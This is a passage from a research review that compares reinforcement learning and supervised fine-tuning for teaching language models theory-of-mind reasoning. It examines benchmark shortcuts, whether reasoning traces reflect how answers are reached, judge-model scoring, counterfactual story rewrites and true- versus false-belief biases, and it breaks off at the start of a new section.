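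Conversations may also make first-order questions harder. In the tomato story from the audit, Ella believes Benjamin's private claim because he left after her, so the first-order answer about her changes to the bathtub while the fourth-order answer stays the same. He et al. found that adding four deceptive statements cut GPT-4's joint accuracy by 32% at first order and 11% at fourth, although its fourth-order accuracy was already low.

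The same calculation weakens the opposite conclusion. Lu and colleagues treated fourth-order questions as the hardest test of what their models had learned, but on this script a rule that doesn't use the names could answer about 90% of them correctly. Their 0.5B model scored 85.8%, which such a rule could match.

### An experiment that would decide

Two changes to Hi-ToM's script would produce stories on which these methods give different answers. The first is to ask only about people who leave late, in rounds with eight or ten characters instead of five. The second is to give the room a glass wall and state that everyone outside can still see in and knows that the others can too.

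| Method | Named people include the first to leave | All named people leave later | Glass wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the first exit | Right | Wrong if the object has moved since | Wrong if the object has moved since |
| Use the earliest exit among those named | Right | Right | Wrong if the object has moved since |
| Work out what each person can see and know | Right | Right | Right |

A model that handled the first change but failed on the second would have learned a procedure that is correct for Hi-ToM but doesn't extend beyond it. Handling both would be much better evidence that the model tracks beliefs, particularly if it had never trained on a story with a glass wall.

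Researchers also need to separate the effect of depth from the effect of how many moves the model has to follow. At every order, the second exit determines the answer to some questions, so they could compare accuracy on those questions alone. If accuracy still rose from first order to fourth, having fewer moves to follow couldn't be the reason. If it fell, that would show that nesting makes questions harder in a way that isn't visible in the ordinary Hi-ToM scores. This comparison needs no new training, only each model's answers and a script that identifies which exit determines each answer. With 120 questions per order, about 24 at first and fourth order would qualify in one-round stories, so it would be better to generate a few thousand more.

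### From first to second order on audited data

Zhong and colleagues trained 7B models only on first-order questions and then tested them on second-order ones. They used OpenToM and ToMATO, two datasets in which their audit found no shortcut.

| | Untrained | After SFT | After RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | 50.7% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| OpenToM, second order (unseen) | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
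| ToMATO, first order | 73.0% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| ToMATO, second order (unseen) | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |

On OpenToM and ToMATO, accuracy falls as beliefs become more deeply nested, as the recursive account predicts, but the RL and SFT models both still score well above the original model. The RL model keeps more of the gain. From first-order to second-order questions, it loses 21 points on OpenToM and about 5 on ToMATO, while the SFT model loses 28 and about 6.

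Depth itself explains only part of the drop in accuracy on OpenToM. When Zhong and colleagues trained on both first- and second-order questions, the RL model scored 95.0% on first-order questions and 87.7% on second-order ones, a gap of about 7 points. The lack of training on second-order questions accounts for about 13 more points of the drop.

The advantage of RL over SFT is less even than the averages suggest:

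| Second-order questions (unseen) | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, whether the object is still in its first place | 51% | 76% | 84% |
| OpenToM, exactly where the object is | 33% | 44% | 59% |
| OpenToM, questions needing a further step | 53% | 76% | 80% |
| ToMATO, knowledge | 60.6% | 76.5% | 87.8% |
| ToMATO, intention | 60.6% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| ToMATO, belief | 59.3% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
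| ToMATO, desire | 66.4% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ToMATO, emotion | 64.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

On ToMATO, about three-quarters of RL's lead comes from questions about knowledge, and RL has no lead on questions about desire or emotion. On OpenToM, RL leads in all three groups of questions. The percentages are whole numbers, so each group probably has about 100 questions, and the overall 9-point lead would then be about 2.4 standard errors. That is reasonable evidence for an advantage, but not for its exact size.

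Some of the second-order gains could come from a simpler strategy, in which a model ignores the outer person and answers "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" as if the question were only about Sally. First-order training would make the model better at this, and its answer would be right whenever the first-order and second-order answers match. He and colleagues measured this overlap for Hi-ToM, where the correct second-order answer matches the first-order one only 31% of the time. GPT-4's own answers matched 72% of the time, so models do tend to ignore the outer person. The overlap is probably larger on OpenToM's questions about whether an object has moved, because the answer can only be yes or no. The questions about the object's exact place are a better guide, and there the RL model gained 26 points over the untrained one. Scoring only the questions where the first-order and second-order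 answers differ would show how much of the gain comes from nesting.

The evidence from audited data also covers only one step, from first order to second order within the same dataset. Zhong and colleagues write that they did not test higher orders because all the available data above second order contain heavy shortcuts.

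## Comparing with supervised training and reading the model's reasoning

On OpenToM and ToMATO, RL with reasoning did better than SFT on unseen second-order questions. When Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM, SFT usually did better. Their SFT models learned to give only the answer. If such a model does as well as one that reasons in writing, the test doesn't require written reasoning. Researchers can also examine the reasoning traces to see whether they contribute to the answers.

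### Training on answers alone

Lu and colleagues trained the same five models by SFT on the same 3,200 questions. SFT gave the higher score in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and test, by margins that ranged from almost nothing to 24 points. These are the averages over the five models:

| Test | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM script, fourth order | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| Original Hi-ToM | 79.8% | 84.5% |
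| ToMi | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| ExploreToM, bare stories | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| ExploreToM, prose | 74.7% | 74.6% |

Most of the gap on ToMi comes from the 0.5B model, which scored 54% after RL but 78% after SFT. So a model of that size can learn to answer ToMi questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM stories, but RL didn't teach it to do so. SFT also did well on the fourth-order questions and the prose stories, which Lu and colleagues had used to show that RL generalizes, so those gains are not specific to RL.

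They add that the SFT results still hold with only 800 training questions. That is true on ToMi, where the average falls by less than a point, but on the original Hi-ToM the average falls by 10 points to 74.3%, below the average for RL with all 3,200 questions.

A model that answers immediately may still track beliefs. It does a lot of computation before producing the first word of its answer, and it could work out what Sally knows then. The SFT results show that models can pass these tests without writing out any reasoning, but they don't show how.

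Lu and colleagues report that SFT cut scores on the school mathematics problems (GSM8K) to nearly zero, whereas RL lowered them by at most 2.8 points.

The SFT models may still be able to do mathematics but skip the working because they were trained on answers of a word or two. Most school problems need several steps. The learning rate was also 20 times higher for SFT than for RL, which could have damaged the models' abilities more generally. Researchers could test these explanations by writing the first line of a solution and letting the model continue from there. Either way, the result is a practical reason to prefer RL, but it isn't evidence that RL teaches theory of mind.

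### Reasoning collapse

DeepSeek's R1 wrote longer reasoning traces as it improved, but Lu and colleagues saw the opposite in their models of 3B and below. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this shortening in the smaller models "reasoning collapse". The 7B model's responses stayed about the same length.

They print four models' responses to the tomato story from the audit. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is, and the correct answer is the red envelope.

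| Model after RL | What the trace contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, long inputs | The moves and exits in order, and a remark that Benjamin's private claim doesn't affect the others' beliefs | Red envelope |
| 3B | Three sentences, one of which wrongly implies that Benjamin last saw the tomato in the red envelope | Red envelope |
| 1.5B | One sentence that leaves out William and Benjamin | Blue bathtub |
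| 0.5B | The words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions | Red envelope |

The 0.5B model's trace is only a placeholder, so it can't have helped the model here. According to Lu and colleagues, the two smallest models often copied the prompt in this way or just repeated the answer. Yet the 0.5B model got 86% of the fourth-order questions right, so it must usually find the answer in some way the trace doesn't show.

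That doesn't prove the model uses a shortcut, since it could be tracking beliefs internally. A short trace can also be adequate. The Sally-Anne test, for example, needs no more reasoning than "Sally left before Anne moved the marble."

Traces may also shrink simply because a long trace earns no extra reward and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. He et al. gave a similar explanation for why step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy on Hi-ToM only from 58.1% to 59.9%. If a small model's long traces lead to more wrong answers than its short ones, RL will favour the short ones.

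"Collapse" describes the 3B model less well than the two smaller ones. Its reasoning traces became shorter, but GPT-4.1, which Lu and colleagues used as a judge, raised its rating of their quality from 0.42 out of 1 before training to 0.60 after.

### Giving one model's trace to another

A trace that contains real reasoning should help another model answer the same question. Lu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on the 600 fourth-order questions. They gave the model the story, the question and a trained model's trace, either whole or without the concluding sentence.

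| Trace given to GPT-4o-mini | Whole trace | Conclusion removed |
|---|---|---|
| From the 3B model | 76.2% | 55.8% |
| From the 7B model for long inputs | 91.8% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5% without a reasoning trace. The traces contain something useful, and the larger model's traces contain more of it. Lu and colleagues conclude that RL can teach larger models reusable reasoning strategies, but they say further investigation is needed to determine what the traces transfer.

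The traces may give away the answer. When we remove the last sentence from the 7B model's trace on the tomato story, the red envelope still appears five times, the bathtub three times and the bucket once. The red envelope is also the last container mentioned. GPT-4o-mini could therefore answer correctly by picking the most frequent container or the last one, without following the argument. The answer is even easier to guess from the 3B model's trace, where the red envelope is the only container mentioned.

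A good trace on Hi-ToM can hardly avoid naming the correct answer, because the answer is the place where Ella last saw the tomato. Researchers can measure how much this matters by writing a program that picks the last container named in each shortened trace. If the program also scored about 77%, the traces would be passing on answers more than reasoning. Researchers could also use the same trace with a different question about the story, such as where Benjamin thinks the tomato is. The trace would help with that question if it recorded everyone's beliefs, but not if it only gave away the answer to the original question.

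### RL with and without reasoning

Zhong and colleagues compared RL with and without reasoning on datasets that had passed their audit.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, OpenToM | 40.6% | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| 7B, OpenToM | 46.4% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| 7B, ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.1% | 90.0% |

Reasoning adds about 10 points for the 7B model on OpenToM and 3 on ToMATO. The gain on ToMATO is fairly even, between 1.7 and 3.9 points on each of the five kinds of question. More than half of the gain on OpenToM comes from the questions about a character's attitude, on which the model scored 76% with reasoning and 36% without. Reasoning adds an average of 5.5 points on the other six groups of questions.

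The 36% on attitude is the same as the untrained model's score, so RL without reasoning did not improve the model on those questions. SFT without reasoning reached 65% on them, so a model can learn a good deal about them without writing a trace. RL may have failed because a model that answers directly tends to give the same answer all eight times, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. If so, writing a trace first would help partly by making the answers more varied, and not only by helping the model think through the story.

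Zhong and colleagues also removed the final answers from the trained model's traces and gave the traces to the original 7B model. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO, about two-thirds of the gain from training on each dataset. This comparison is cleaner than one with GPT-4o-mini because the trained model started as this same 7B model. But a trace can contain the conclusion before the final answer, so these traces may give away answers too.

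Zhong and colleagues had three doctoral students independently sort the trained model's mistakes, and kept the labels on which at least two agreed. In about half of the genuine mistakes, the model lost track of the right person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. In about 15% of the errors, the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option. When the researchers added a reward for naming whose belief is in question at each level, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on OpenToM and 1.9 on ToMATO.

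They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. The students marked the sentences that decide the answer in 100 stories. In 89% of cases, all the marked sentences were among the three that the trained model's last layer weighted most heavily. Without the same figure for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of this is due to training.

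### If-then rules instead of free reasoning

In October 2026, Oh and colleagues tried a much more constrained trace, a single if-then rule that connects what a character perceives, believes and does. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. A suitable rule would be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte."

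They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B on Hi-ToM, ToMi, OpenToM and BigToM, a benchmark that also asks about characters' actions. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, answer only | 45.5% |
| No training, rule and answer | 52.4% |
| SFT on rules and answers | 61.4% |
| SFT on answers only | 66.7% |
| RL with free reasoning | 67.0% |
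| RL with rules | 74.2% |

RL with free reasoning does no better here than SFT on answers alone, which fits the results of Lu and colleagues. SFT on rules and answers does worse than SFT on answers alone, so training a model to copy good rules isn't enough.

Rules had a 7-point lead over free reasoning, but the two groups of models didn't start from the same place. Before RL, Oh and colleagues gave the rule models a short SFT warm-up, using up to 100 examples per benchmark with rules written by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They report in an appendix that the lead shrinks to 0.84 points without this warm-up.

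They also tested whether the rules help only because they are short. They trained models on Hi-ToM to reason freely in about one sentence, and we can compare these with the rule models with and without the warm-up:

| Type of trace | Hi-ToM, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 35.7% |
| Free reasoning, about one sentence | 37.4% |
| Rule, no warm-up | 38.5% |
| Rule, with warm-up | 47.2% |

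Without the warm-up, rules score only about one point higher than short free reasoning, so most of the benefit depends on the warm-up. A fairer comparison would also give the free-reasoning models a hundred good traces to learn from first. Each figure comes from a single run per model on 180 questions.

Oh and colleagues then gave the trained models' rules to GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with 1.5B parameters or fewer lowered its accuracy, while rules from larger models raised it, except for the 3B model's rules on Hi-ToM. Many of the small models' rules make no sense. In a ToMi story where Noah leaves the patio while a sweater is in a bucket, the 0.5B model wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." It then correctly answered that he will look in the bucket.

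Yet the 0.5B model scored 7 points higher on ToMi and 12 points higher on BigToM when it wrote rules than when it reasoned freely. If its rules are often nonsense, the reasoning in them is unlikely to explain these gains. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so these results don't show that writing rules helps a model on an unfamiliar test.

### A puzzling score on Hi-ToM

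After RL with free reasoning, Oh and colleagues' 7B model scored only 46.1% on Hi-ToM, while the two 2025 studies both reached about 83% with a 7B model. Oh and colleagues don't explain why in their paper or its appendices, but the set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM training questions | 2,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Passes over the questions | 2 | Up to 10 | 2 |
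| Answers sampled in total on these questions | 64,000 | Up to 72,000 | About 11,500 |
| Form of the answer | Name of a container | One of 15 options | One of 15 options |
| Accuracy on Hi-ToM, 7B | 83.3% | 82.9% | 46.1% |

SFT on answers alone also reached only 49.4% in the study by Oh and colleagues, so the problem isn't specific to RL. A shortage of questions can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues' 7B model scored 81.7% after SFT on just 800 questions, only some of them from Hi-ToM. Having to choose among 15 options doesn't explain the low score by itself either, since Sarangi and Salam used the same format.

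The most plausible explanation is that the answer format was harder and the model had too little training to master it. The prompts also leave out Hi-ToM's assumptions, such as when a listener believes a claim, so the model had to infer them from the answers. Training the same model for ten epochs would show whether it needed only more training.

Sources also disagree on the dataset's size. Oh and colleagues list 1,200 Hi-ToM questions, but *Decompose-ToM* (2025) counts 600. He and colleagues used two prompts for each story, one with reasoning and one without, so the larger set may contain every question twice. But any copies of training questions in the test would have raised the score.

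Even with rules, the 7B model scored only 57.4% on Hi-ToM, far below what the two earlier teams achieved with free reasoning. Whatever its cause, this low score limits what we can conclude about rules. They may help a model learn faster when training is short but make little difference when it is longer.

### The limits of judges and traces

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so Lu et al. and Zhong et al. both had language models score them. Lu et al. asked GPT-4.1 to rate each trace on how coherent it was and how well it matched the facts of the story, then combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

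| Model | Trace quality | Fourth-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B for long inputs, untrained | 0.515 | 17.8% |
| 7B for long inputs, after RL | 0.717 | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.826 | 58.7% |

DeepSeek-v3 has the best traces by this measure, but its accuracy is 36 points lower than the trained 7B model's. GPT-4.1 may score fluent writing too highly, or the 7B model may reach many of its answers in ways that its traces don't show.

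Lu and colleagues' judging setup may also have inflated the improvement after RL. They gave GPT-4.1 the correct answer each time, but not the story when it rated coherence. A trace that reaches the correct answer could look more coherent for that reason alone, and far more traces reached it after RL. Comparing only traces with correct answers, before and after training, would remove this effect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have its own biases and that human evaluation would be a better standard.

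Zhong and colleagues scored the traces by averaging the ratings of two judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After training on OpenToM, logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10, and "faithfulness" rose from 2.2 to 9.4. Faithfulness here means that the trace sticks to the story, not that it shows how the model reached its answer. After training on ExploreToM, which has many shortcuts, logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 while faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8. A trace of a few words can hardly misstate the story, so it scores well on faithfulness even if it contains no reasoning.

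Even a perfect judge could only assess whether the text is good reasoning. The model may have reached its answer in another way, as the 0.5B model did when it wrote its placeholder. Trace transfer doesn't settle this either, because it shows what a second model can do with a trace, not whether the first model used it.

A more direct test is to edit a model's own trace and see whether its answer changes. None of these three teams reports doing this. In the tomato story, we could rewrite the steps about Ella so that she leaves after Mila has moved the tomato to the bathtub, and then let the model finish. If its answer changes from "the red envelope" to "the bathtub", the model is using the trace; if not, the answer comes from somewhere else.

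## Changing the story or the answer format

Researchers can edit the story instead of the trace to test whether a model's answer depends on what the character knows. This also works for models that write no trace.

### One pair, worked by hand

Here are two versions of a short story:

- Mara puts a key in a drawer and goes out. Tom moves the key to a jar.
- Mara puts a key in a drawer and stays. Tom moves the key to a jar while she watches.

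The question in both versions is where Mara thinks the key is. A belief-tracking procedure records where she last knew it to be. The record starts as "drawer" and changes only when Mara sees the key being moved, so the procedure gives "drawer" in the first version and "jar" in the second. A "last container" rule doesn't check who is present, so it gives "jar" in both.

| Method | Mara goes out | Mara stays | Questions right | Pairs right |
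|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last container | Jar (wrong) | Jar (right) | 50% | 0% |
| First container | Drawer (right) | Drawer (wrong) | 50% | 0% |
| Random choice | Either | Either | 50% | 25% |
| Belief tracking | Drawer (right) | Jar (right) | 100% | 100% |

A single accuracy score depends on the mix of stories. If Mara goes out in nine stories out of ten, the first-container rule scores 90%. But it gets no pairs right, because it ignores the edited fact and so fails one version of every pair.

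But a pair only catches rules that ignore the edit. The rule "if the character leaves, name the first container, otherwise the last" passes this pair. It fails on a third version, in which Mara goes out but comes back before Tom moves the key. A good test therefore edits several facts and includes some edits that should not change the answer, such as changing the colour of the jar.

### Rewriting OpenToM and ToMATO

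Zhong and colleagues tested their trained 7B models on counterfactual rewrites, which are minimal edits of a story that change the correct answer. GPT-5 found the words that determine the answer, changed them (from "like" to "dislike", for example) and checked the result.

| Model and dataset | Original stories | Rewritten stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, OpenToM | 45.0% | 46.0% | +1.0 |
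| SFT, OpenToM | 83.1% | 66.0% | −17.1 |
| RL with reasoning, OpenToM | 89.1% | 81.2% | −7.9 |
| Untrained, ToMATO | 69.0% | 68.0% | −1.0 |
| SFT, ToMATO | 87.9% | 73.8% | −14.1 |
| RL with reasoning, ToMATO | 90.0% | 85.3% | −4.7 |

The untrained model does about equally well on the original and rewritten versions, so the rewrites don't seem to be much harder. The RL model keeps about four-fifths of its gain over the untrained model on both datasets. The SFT model keeps about half of its gain on OpenToM and less than a third on ToMATO, where it scores only 6 points above the untrained model.

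### A lower bound on consistent answers

These averages don't tell us how often a model gets both versions of the same story right. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest share that the averages allow. Let a be the accuracy on the originals, c the accuracy on the rewrites, and b the share of pairs with both answers right. The share of pairs with at least one right answer is a + c − b, because adding a and c counts the pairs in b twice. That share can't exceed 1, so:

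b ≥ a + c − 1

Dividing by a gives the share of correctly answered originals for which the model also gets the rewrite right:

consistency ≥ (a + c − 1) / a

For the two models on OpenToM:

RL: (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 ≈ 0.79

SFT: (0.831 + 0.660 − 1) / 0.831 ≈ 0.59

On ToMATO, the bounds are 0.84 for RL and 0.70 for SFT. The last-container rule gets exactly one version of each pair right, so its two accuracies always add up to 1 and its bound is zero.

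The true consistency can be higher, because the averages fit many different sets of answers. Here are the two extremes for 100 pairs, using the RL model's OpenToM scores rounded to 89% and 81%:

| | Least consistent | Most consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 70 | 81 |
| Only the original right | 19 | 8 |
| Only the rewrite right | 11 | 0 |
| Neither right | 0 | 11 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.91 |

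The upper limit is c/a, or 1 if c is larger than a. Comparing the limits makes the case for RL stronger than the lower bounds alone do:

| | SFT | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| ToMATO | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.95 |

Even in the best case for SFT and the worst case for RL, the two are about equally consistent. In any other case, leaving aside sampling error, RL is more consistent. The untrained model's averages on OpenToM don't narrow down its consistency, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

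The calculation also assumes that both averages cover the same questions. The trained models' original scores equal their scores on the full test sets, but the untrained model's differ by about 1.5 points. If some questions had no usable rewrite, the bounds would be slightly off.

Publishing the answers to each pair would replace the range with an exact figure and show what kind of mistake the model makes on a rewrite. If the model repeats the answer to the original, that suggests it failed to process the edit or relied on a rule that ignores it, whereas a different wrong answer suggests it took the edit into account but reasoned incorrectly.

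### Faulty edits and unfamiliar wording

Zhong and colleagues inspected the RL model's remaining errors by hand and found that most came from GPT-5 edits that left the correct answer unclear. For example, in one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within reach, and Grant moves one away from him. Matthew's attitude should be negative. Changing "loves" to "dislikes" would make the answer unclear, because he might be pleased that the banana is gone, or he might not care.

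Removing the ambiguous pairs made the RL model's drop smaller. A fair comparison requires removing the same pairs when scoring the SFT model, since an unclear answer key can lower either model's score.

Edits like these also test a limited kind of understanding, because a model could pass many of them by linking "dislike" to a negative attitude, without working out what anybody knows. Changing whether Matthew saw the banana being moved would test belief better.

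Part of the SFT model's drop may also come from unfamiliar text. In a separate test, GPT-5 moved OpenToM's household stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport without changing their logic or correct answers. The SFT model still lost 7.1 points, and the RL model lost 0.9. Subtracting these losses from the drops on the counterfactual rewrites leaves about 10 points for SFT and 7 for RL. This correction is rough, because a new setting changes many more words than a minimal edit does. But it suggests that RL's advantage comes more from being less affected by new wording than from being more sensitive to the facts that decide the answer.

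### Altered tests for general-purpose reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested much larger models that companies had trained to reason about all kinds of problems. They wrote new stories based on the alterations that had led GPT-3.5 to answer wrongly in 2023, since the published stories might have been in the newer models' training data. In one, Jake wants to drive to Leiden and sees a road sign pointing there, but he can't read. In another, Lin phones Adu to say that he is about to move a flower, and Adu believes him.

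A model earned full marks on a question if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked why. The scores below are averages over 14 questions on seven stories. The middle column leaves out two stories that nearly every model failed.

| Model | All seven stories | Five stories | The two hardest stories |
|---|---|---|---|
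| Claude, thinking on | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Claude, thinking off | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Claude is the only model whose scores with and without thinking can be compared. Thinking raised its score by half a mark on each of six questions and lowered it on none. But those six questions come from only four stories, and four differences would all be in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

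De Haan and colleagues argue that RLVR adds robustness, not a new kind of reasoning, partly because Claude could often find the right answer without thinking first when questioned. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and then labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. Thinking also made little difference on ordinary tests. Claude's average was the same either way on the Strange Stories, a set of tales about lies, jokes and sarcasm. On a test of memory and nested beliefs, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

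The evidence for the claim about RLVR is indirect. Comparing Claude with thinking on and off measures the benefit of writing a reasoning trace, because turning thinking off doesn't undo Claude's training. For a direct test, de Haan and colleagues suggest comparing trained models with their own base models by pass@k.

The two hardest stories follow the Sally-Anne plot, except that the moved object is in plain view. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see it there. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, and called the story "a classic false belief task". It seems to have followed a memorised plot. De Haan and colleagues argue instead that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Adding the sentence "Adu sees the flower as he walks in" would help to decide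 between the two explanations, because a model that still answered "the chest" would be following the plot.

### Taking away the answer options

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found no general advantage for reasoning models. They compared five of them with non-reasoning counterparts on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark covering beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. In each cell, the non-reasoning model's score comes first:

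| Comparison | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

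The reasoning models scored higher in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lower in all five on ToMATO, and higher in two on Hi-ToM. Gong and colleagues then removed the 15 answer options from Hi-ToM and asked the models to name the container. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it.

Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 8 points when the question listed the possible containers, but raised it by about 12 points when the list was removed. The list should make little difference to someone who has worked out where Oliver thinks the tangerine is. A researcher who used only one format would get the wrong idea of how thinking affects this model.

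Gong and colleagues read the traces and concluded that listing answer options encourages a shortcut. The reasoning models tended to pick an option and then try to justify it, but they went through the story in order when no options were listed.

The limit on response length is another possible explanation. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English. Many of these responses may have hit the limit before the model gave its answer. Considering 15 options uses tokens, so removing them would let more responses finish.

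Several of Gong and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Forcing Qwen3-8B to stop thinking and answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score to 70.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. R1 did worst on fourth-order questions, where it tended to write long answers. It scored 19.6% on them, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Gong and colleagues take such results as evidence that long deliberation harms social reasoning. Counting the unfinished responses, or repeating the test with a much higher token limit, would show how much of the harm comes from the cut-off.

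Their findings don't contradict those of de Haan and colleagues, who used stories only a few sentences long and had people grade the answers. Long stories with 15 answer options give a reasoning model many more chances to make a mistake or reach its token limit.

Removing the options is a fair test only if the story contains the answer. Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options until the model had finished thinking. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. One ToMBench question is about why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang, and a model can produce a sensible reason that isn't among the options.

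The same change would be an easy test of small models trained on Hi-ToM because it requires no further training. Lu and colleagues could give their models the options, and Sarangi and Salam could remove them. A large drop would mean that part of the gain depends on the format, as with FANToM's list questions.

### Balanced true and false beliefs

Two studies from 2026 used a set of 192 short passages in which every false-belief story has a true-belief twin. Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, which vary whether the character sees the object being moved, whether the last sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or goes to get it, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. A model that always names the first location, or always the last, therefore scores 50%. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations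 as the next word, rather than asking for a written answer.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, including the Qwen2.5 family. Only 14 gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had no significant effect.

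*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models and found that larger models do better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table gives its results for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, before any post-training. Each figure covers 48 passages.

| Wording and type of story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
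| "Goes to get", false belief | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| "Goes to get", true belief | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| "Thinks", false belief | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| "Thinks", true belief | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

With "thinks", the 13B model nearly always gives the old location, whether or not the character saw the move. It gets 93.8% of the false-belief passages right, but gets both versions right in at most 18.8% of the pairs. With "goes to get", the 7B model nearly always gives the object's real location.

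This is likely because people tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, so the word "thinks" suggests a false belief. Trott and colleagues found a bias of about the same size in people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the word's effect directly. They measured how "thinks" changes the internal activity of a 7B model, then added that change while the model read "goes to get" passages. Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones. They note that this bias could exist alongside genuine reasoning about beliefs.

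Post-training had mixed effects. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better than base models on false-belief items that used "goes to get". Models trained to reason did better overall than base models, but their results depended even more on the wording. The test measures only next-word prediction, so these models could not write a reasoning trace, and their results don't show how they would do in normal use.

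Reasoning models that do write a trace can be just as lopsided. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study on a paraphrased version of ToMi:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

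With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's average accuracy stays the same, but it goes from moderate accuracy on both kinds of story to answering nearly all false-belief stories correctly and most true-belief stories incorrectly. More effort raises o1's true-belief accuracy from 37% to 49%, so longer reasoning doesn't always cause this imbalance.

The same bias could inflate the gains of a small model trained mostly on false-belief questions. The model could earn more reward just by treating "thinks" as a sign that the character is wrong. Its accuracy on true-belief stories would then fall.

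## Training on other data, and why the studies disagree

The 7B models that did best on rewritten stories were trained on OpenToM or ToMATO, both of which passed the shortcut audit. The three datasets that Sarangi and Salam used for training all failed it. If shortcuts in the training questions prevent transfer, a model trained on data screened for them should also improve on tests from other sources. Zhong and colleagues report that their model did.

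### Results on OpenToM and ToMATO

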